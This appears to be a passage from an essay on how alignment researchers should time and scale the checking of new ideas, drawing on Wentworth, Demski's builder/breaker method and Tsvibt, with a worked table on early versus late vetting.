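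| When researchers check | Ideas they develop | Years of work | Right ideas left | Years of work per right idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after six months | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6.25 |
| At the start and after six months | 120 | 60 | 24 | 2.5 |

Early checks save a great deal of work, and they suit a field that has many right ideas and needs only a few of them. But if the field has only one right idea, that idea has an 80% chance of surviving when researchers wait to check it and a 24% chance when they check it early. People who think alignment depends on one rare insight therefore have a good reason to wait, if they can.

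### When to check and how hard

Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) describes two kinds of researcher who need opposite advice. Some never turn an idea into something definite, although he thinks most of the value comes from doing so. People who have written about an idea for two years without applying it to a new case should worry that they are making this mistake. Others make an idea definite too soon, using whatever definition is most readily available, and anyone who had a theorem within a week should worry about that.

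The checks also differ in how much work they take. Demski says that in builder/breaker, the plans and objections are informal at an early stage and formal at a late one. The bottle cap belongs to the early stage. Anyone can consider it in a minute, and it improved the definition without a proof. A new idea can probably survive that sort of question if its author responds to a failure by changing the idea instead of dropping it. Demski thinks it's a good sign when a Breaker has only fiddly technical objections, because this suggests that the informal idea is plausible and ready for more formal work. Tsvibt similarly recommends alternating between producing ideas and cutting them down. Researchers should doubt their ideas thoroughly enough to find out why they can't work, but this doesn't mean "smush your butterfly ideas".

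Protecting an idea from strict checks makes most sense while it belongs to one or two people, takes little work to maintain and is still changing as they try it on new cases. Strict checks matter more once other people start to rely on the idea, because a mistake then wastes their time too. They matter most when somebody wants to use the idea to argue that an AI system is safe to run, since the mistake may then be impossible to undo. Authors should also be stricter with themselves when they have something to gain. Tsvibt advises researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding.

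Researchers have argued for years about how to define "optimiser", and they use the word in arguments about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, so the concept is no longer too new to be tested. Anyone who relies on it in such an argument should at least say whether a ball rolling downhill counts as an optimiser, and whether the conclusion would change if it did.
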